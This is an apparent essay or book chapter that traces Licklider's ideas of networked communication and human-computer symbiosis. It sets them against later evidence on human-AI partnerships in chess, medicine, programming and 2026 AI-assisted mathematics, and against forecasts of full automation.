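In April 1968 Licklider and Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device", reprinted in Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). The user in the 1963 example borrows programs and never speaks to another person, whereas the 1968 paper is about people communicating with each other. The paper opens with the prediction that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face.

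The argument depends on the authors' definition of communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build, maintain and use a model together. People come to a project meeting with different mental models of the project. Nobody can inspect another person's model, and even its owner can't run it twice to check the result. Once the participants put a model where all of them can see and change it, they can find out whether they are talking about the same thing. They can do this on a shared computer but not over a telephone, which carries only their words.

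Their evidence was one meeting that Engelbart had organized at SRI. The participants sat around six screens, used mice to point, and called up the files behind each speaker's outline. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. This was the impression of enthusiastic participants, and there was no comparison group. Because everybody was in the same room, the meeting is better evidence for the value of shared displays than for communication at a distance.

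The paper also explained how messages would travel, which the memo had not. Each site would have an identical small "message processor" that would briefly store each message, send it on, and detect and correct errors. A user could run a program remotely on the computer it was written for, which avoids the problem of moving the Berkeley program to SDC. File owners would give particular people "keys" to read, change or run their files.

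Licklider and Taylor estimated the cost at just under $11 per person per hour, or $16 if people used their consoles and personal files for only a quarter of the working month. A day trip from Boston to Washington also came to $16 an hour, counting $64 in fares and $64 for four hours of travel time, spread over eight hours of work. They expected the $5 processing cost to fall below 65 cents within six years. The $3 transmission cost was falling much more slowly, and they worried that it would become the main cost.

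They predicted online communities based on common interests rather than location, and a personal program called an OLIVER that would know its owner's friends and priorities and handle minor matters. They thought the effect on society would depend mainly on whether being online was a privilege or a right. If only a favoured few had access, the network could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

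### Who deserves the credit

The 1968 paper cannot have inspired the ARPANET, since Taylor had started the project two years earlier. The memo could have, and Fano calls the internet "the embodiment" of the intergalactic network that Licklider was talking about in 1963. The comparison is reasonable, since people do search distant computers, borrow programs and leave things for others to find, but it does not show that the memo caused any of this. Licklider's office had no plan to build a general network while he ran it, and Taylor adopted one for other reasons and with a different design. The memo's distribution list does not include Taylor, Roberts or Sutherland. They may have read it anyway, but Roberts credited a conversation with Licklider. That conversation and the time-sharing laboratories were Licklider's clearest contributions, and without the laboratories there would have been much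 less to connect.

Popular accounts often date the idea to 1962. Gettysburg College's *The INTERNET*, a set of course slides, describes Licklider proposing a "Galactic Network" at MIT in August of that year, and the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1960s* lists memos on the subject under 1962, before his move to ARPA. But the well-known memo is from April 1963, and Licklider worked at BBN in August 1962. The error may come from a paper on online communication that he wrote with Welden Clark. They presented it at a conference in May 1962, but Living Internet's *J.C.R. Licklider And The Universal Network* dates it to August and places the memos after he joined ARPA. The museum also describes a network connecting everyone on the globe, which is much closer to the 1968 paper than to the dozen or so computers in the 1963 memo.

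## How does symbiosis compare with later ideas of AI augmenting people?

Licklider's 1960 article gives three points on which to compare later proposals. People would set the goals and judge the results, the computer would help to work out what the problem was as well as to solve it, and the partnership would think much more effectively than "man alone". Licklider did not claim that the pair would do better than a computer working alone, since no computer of 1960 could have done the job alone. Much of the argument today is about whether people and computers together do better than computers alone.

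In 1988 Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had thought interactive computing would double or triple a person's productivity, or even multiply it by ten, and that he still thought so.

### Engelbart, the AI researchers and Sutherland

Douglas Engelbart, who worked at SRI with funding from Licklider's office, wanted to improve the person. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treated an individual and their tools, concepts, methods, language and training as a single system. Engelbart reasoned that people act on the world through limited motor channels and learn about it through limited senses, so they already depend on learned methods and tools to deal with anything complicated. To show how much the tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He also imagined a machine that let a writer rearrange a draft easily. It would speed up typing, and easier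 revision would also change how people compose.

Like Licklider, Engelbart cared about problems that nobody had yet stated clearly. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and derive solutions. The person sets every goal and makes every judgement, and augmentation is judged against what the same person could do before. In Licklider's terms, this is closer to "mechanically extended man" than to symbiosis, because the system contains only one organism. It also means that Engelbart's programme did not depend on there being an interim period before machines took over. Licklider had some sympathy with this approach. He recalled working harder than most of his colleagues on what he called an "intermedium", which would improve the computer by reorganizing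 it and the user by helping them learn.

Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who had been consultants to Licklider's group at BBN, shared his enthusiasm for interactive computing but wanted it for a different purpose. A quarter of a century later, Licklider said they had seen it as a "neat and convenient" way to write artificial intelligence programs. He thought it would be essential until machines took over. The disagreement had little effect on what anybody built in the 1960s, since both sides needed consoles and time-sharing. In 1961 Licklider advised the Air Force to fund both lines of research.

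Ivan Sutherland, Licklider's successor, had had the TX-2 to himself as a student and was already convinced that interactive use was valuable. But he remembered a less encouraging experiment at SDC, which compared programmers working at a terminal with others working off-line. He told Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with Ivan Sutherland*, that the programmers preferred the terminal, but that the gap between good and bad programmers was far larger than the gap between the two ways of working. He called the experiment double blind, which it can't have been, since programmers know whether they are at a terminal. The result also provides little evidence about formulative thinking, because the programmers presumably had set problems to solve.

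### Chess, wages and benchmarks

The best-known later example of a partnership comes from chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines' analysis. The pair decided which positions to examine more deeply and judged the results, much as Licklider had proposed. However, they had no problem to formulate, because the rules of chess fix the goal. The advantage of such partnerships also faded as chess programs improved, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs.

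The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more concerned with who benefits. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he argued that workers whom a machine complements remain indispensable and can bargain for a share of the gains, while workers whom it replaces lose that power. He also argued that most of the value of technology comes from doing things that people could not do before. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, he wrote, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but would still have been living with tunics and clay pots. In his view researchers, firms and the tax system all favour replacement more than they should.

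Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson applied this to testing in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025). Most benchmarks score a model working by itself, which rewards developers for building substitutes for people. They proposed having a person and a model do the task together, in "centaur evaluations" named after the chess teams. Licklider similarly compared the partnership with "man alone". To find out whether the person is still contributing, an evaluator would also have to test the model alone.

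The best case for automation uses Licklider's own reasoning. He objected to batch processing because a battle would be over before the commander had an answer. Once a machine can choose the tactic as well as calculate its effects, the commander becomes the source of delay. Licklider also estimated that preparation took up 85 per cent of his thinking time. However fast the computer does that preparation, the thinking left to the person limits the gain, unless the machine does that too. Automated work is also easier to multiply, since each new partnership needs another person.

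Brynjolfsson's argument gives reasons to worry about who would gain from automation, but it does not show that the automated work would be worse. Experiments would be needed to test that.

### Why a pair can lose to the machine

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, than on creating things, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Most of these systems are now obsolete, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. A more durable finding is that pairs tended to outperform their better member when that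 was the person, and to do worse than it when it was the AI.

In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The people did better with the AI than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all its answers. In another experiment, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

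The arithmetic is simple if the person sees the machine's answer and has the last word. Suppose the machine is right in a share *m* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. The pair is then right in

*m* − *fm* + *c*(1 − *m*)

of cases, and it beats the machine only if *f* is less than *c*(1 − *m*)/*m*. Take a person who corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the person can afford to spoil up to 5.6 per cent of its right answers. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.5 per cent. So a person whose judgement stays the same can turn from a help into a hindrance simply because the machine improves.

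Newer experiments with language models are broadly consistent with this. Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, randomly gave some of 92 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patient care than doctors with only the usual resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher than the doctors using it, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

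The general public did much worse. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Users often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions. This is a version of Licklider's language problem, because people still have to know what to tell the machines even though the machines now accept ordinary English.

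Neither study tested work in which people have to decide what to make. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) came closer, with a field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems. One person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two people without it. This supports Licklider's original claim that a person working with a computer would outperform a person alone. The experiment did not score AI working alone, so it cannot show whether the person was needed.

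People are also poor judges of how much a partnership helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluator METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 programmers. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about any unmeasured claim of time saved, including Licklider and Taylor's estimate for Engelbart's meeting.

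### What people contributed in mathematics

In mathematics, a person's poor judgement can waste time but is less likely to spoil a right answer, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. If partnerships between people and computers keep an advantage anywhere, mathematics seems a promising place to look.

Work published in November 2025 still resembled the 1960 division of labour. Mathematicians including Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano chose 67 problems and tried them on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by writing and revising programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the group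 took a day or two for each, working in many fields where its members were not experts.

By August 2026 people were contributing much less to some results. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude was asked to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic credits the key ideas to two of 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the problem. Thirteen others fed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Anthropic says people gave the model "some encouraging prompts" when it doubted its result. Two of the company's mathematicians then checked the paper and wrote a concise version for experts.

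OpenAI's solution in September to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, used far more machinery. According to Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached a proposed solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The extent of the human contribution is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether private sessions that he and Levent Alpöge had held with OpenAI's Codex had informed the company's work.

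Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student. By his account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search on an easier version of the problem and steered it towards a setting where two ideas might combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib organizations endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

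Alpöge chose the goal and helped to find the right form of the problem, and he and the model did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. It is harder to say whether they did better than the model would have alone, because nobody has reported running the same search without him. The nearest comparison is the August attempt, which had little guidance and produced only a partial result. That could mean that his guidance mattered a great deal, or that the model had improved in three months.

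Licklider assigned the judging of results to people, but software did most of it for this proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Licklider also wanted computers to prepare the way for insights, but this proof came without one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

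The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be intelligible to people and give them understanding. This reasonably describes what mathematicians want from proofs, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Tao had already suggested a practical response in a lecture that summer, which was for mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. People would then often start work after the machine had finished.

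### Is the interim ending?

Opinion among people who follow AI in mathematics changed quickly. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By late November, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggested that people would remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest mental endeavour. The August judgement no longer looks tenable for proving theorems.

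Cryptography offers a similar example on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported in *Discovering Cryptographic Weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that a model working with one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. One person was still involved, but the partnership replaced a good deal of expert labour.

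These successes come from fields where answers are fairly easy to check. In *How Good Are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at Real Work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Licklider reserved the jobs of choosing what matters and judging the result for people, so on this evidence the interim is not over for research of this kind.

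Forecasters disagree about how long that will last. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI Researchers Debate What We Should Do Next*, also from November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median date for full automation was 2040.

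The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That shows people with AI outperforming people without it, as Licklider predicted for the interim. It is only indirect evidence that machines could soon work without people, and the Epoch results suggest that something is still missing. But machine abilities have recently advanced sooner than forecast. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
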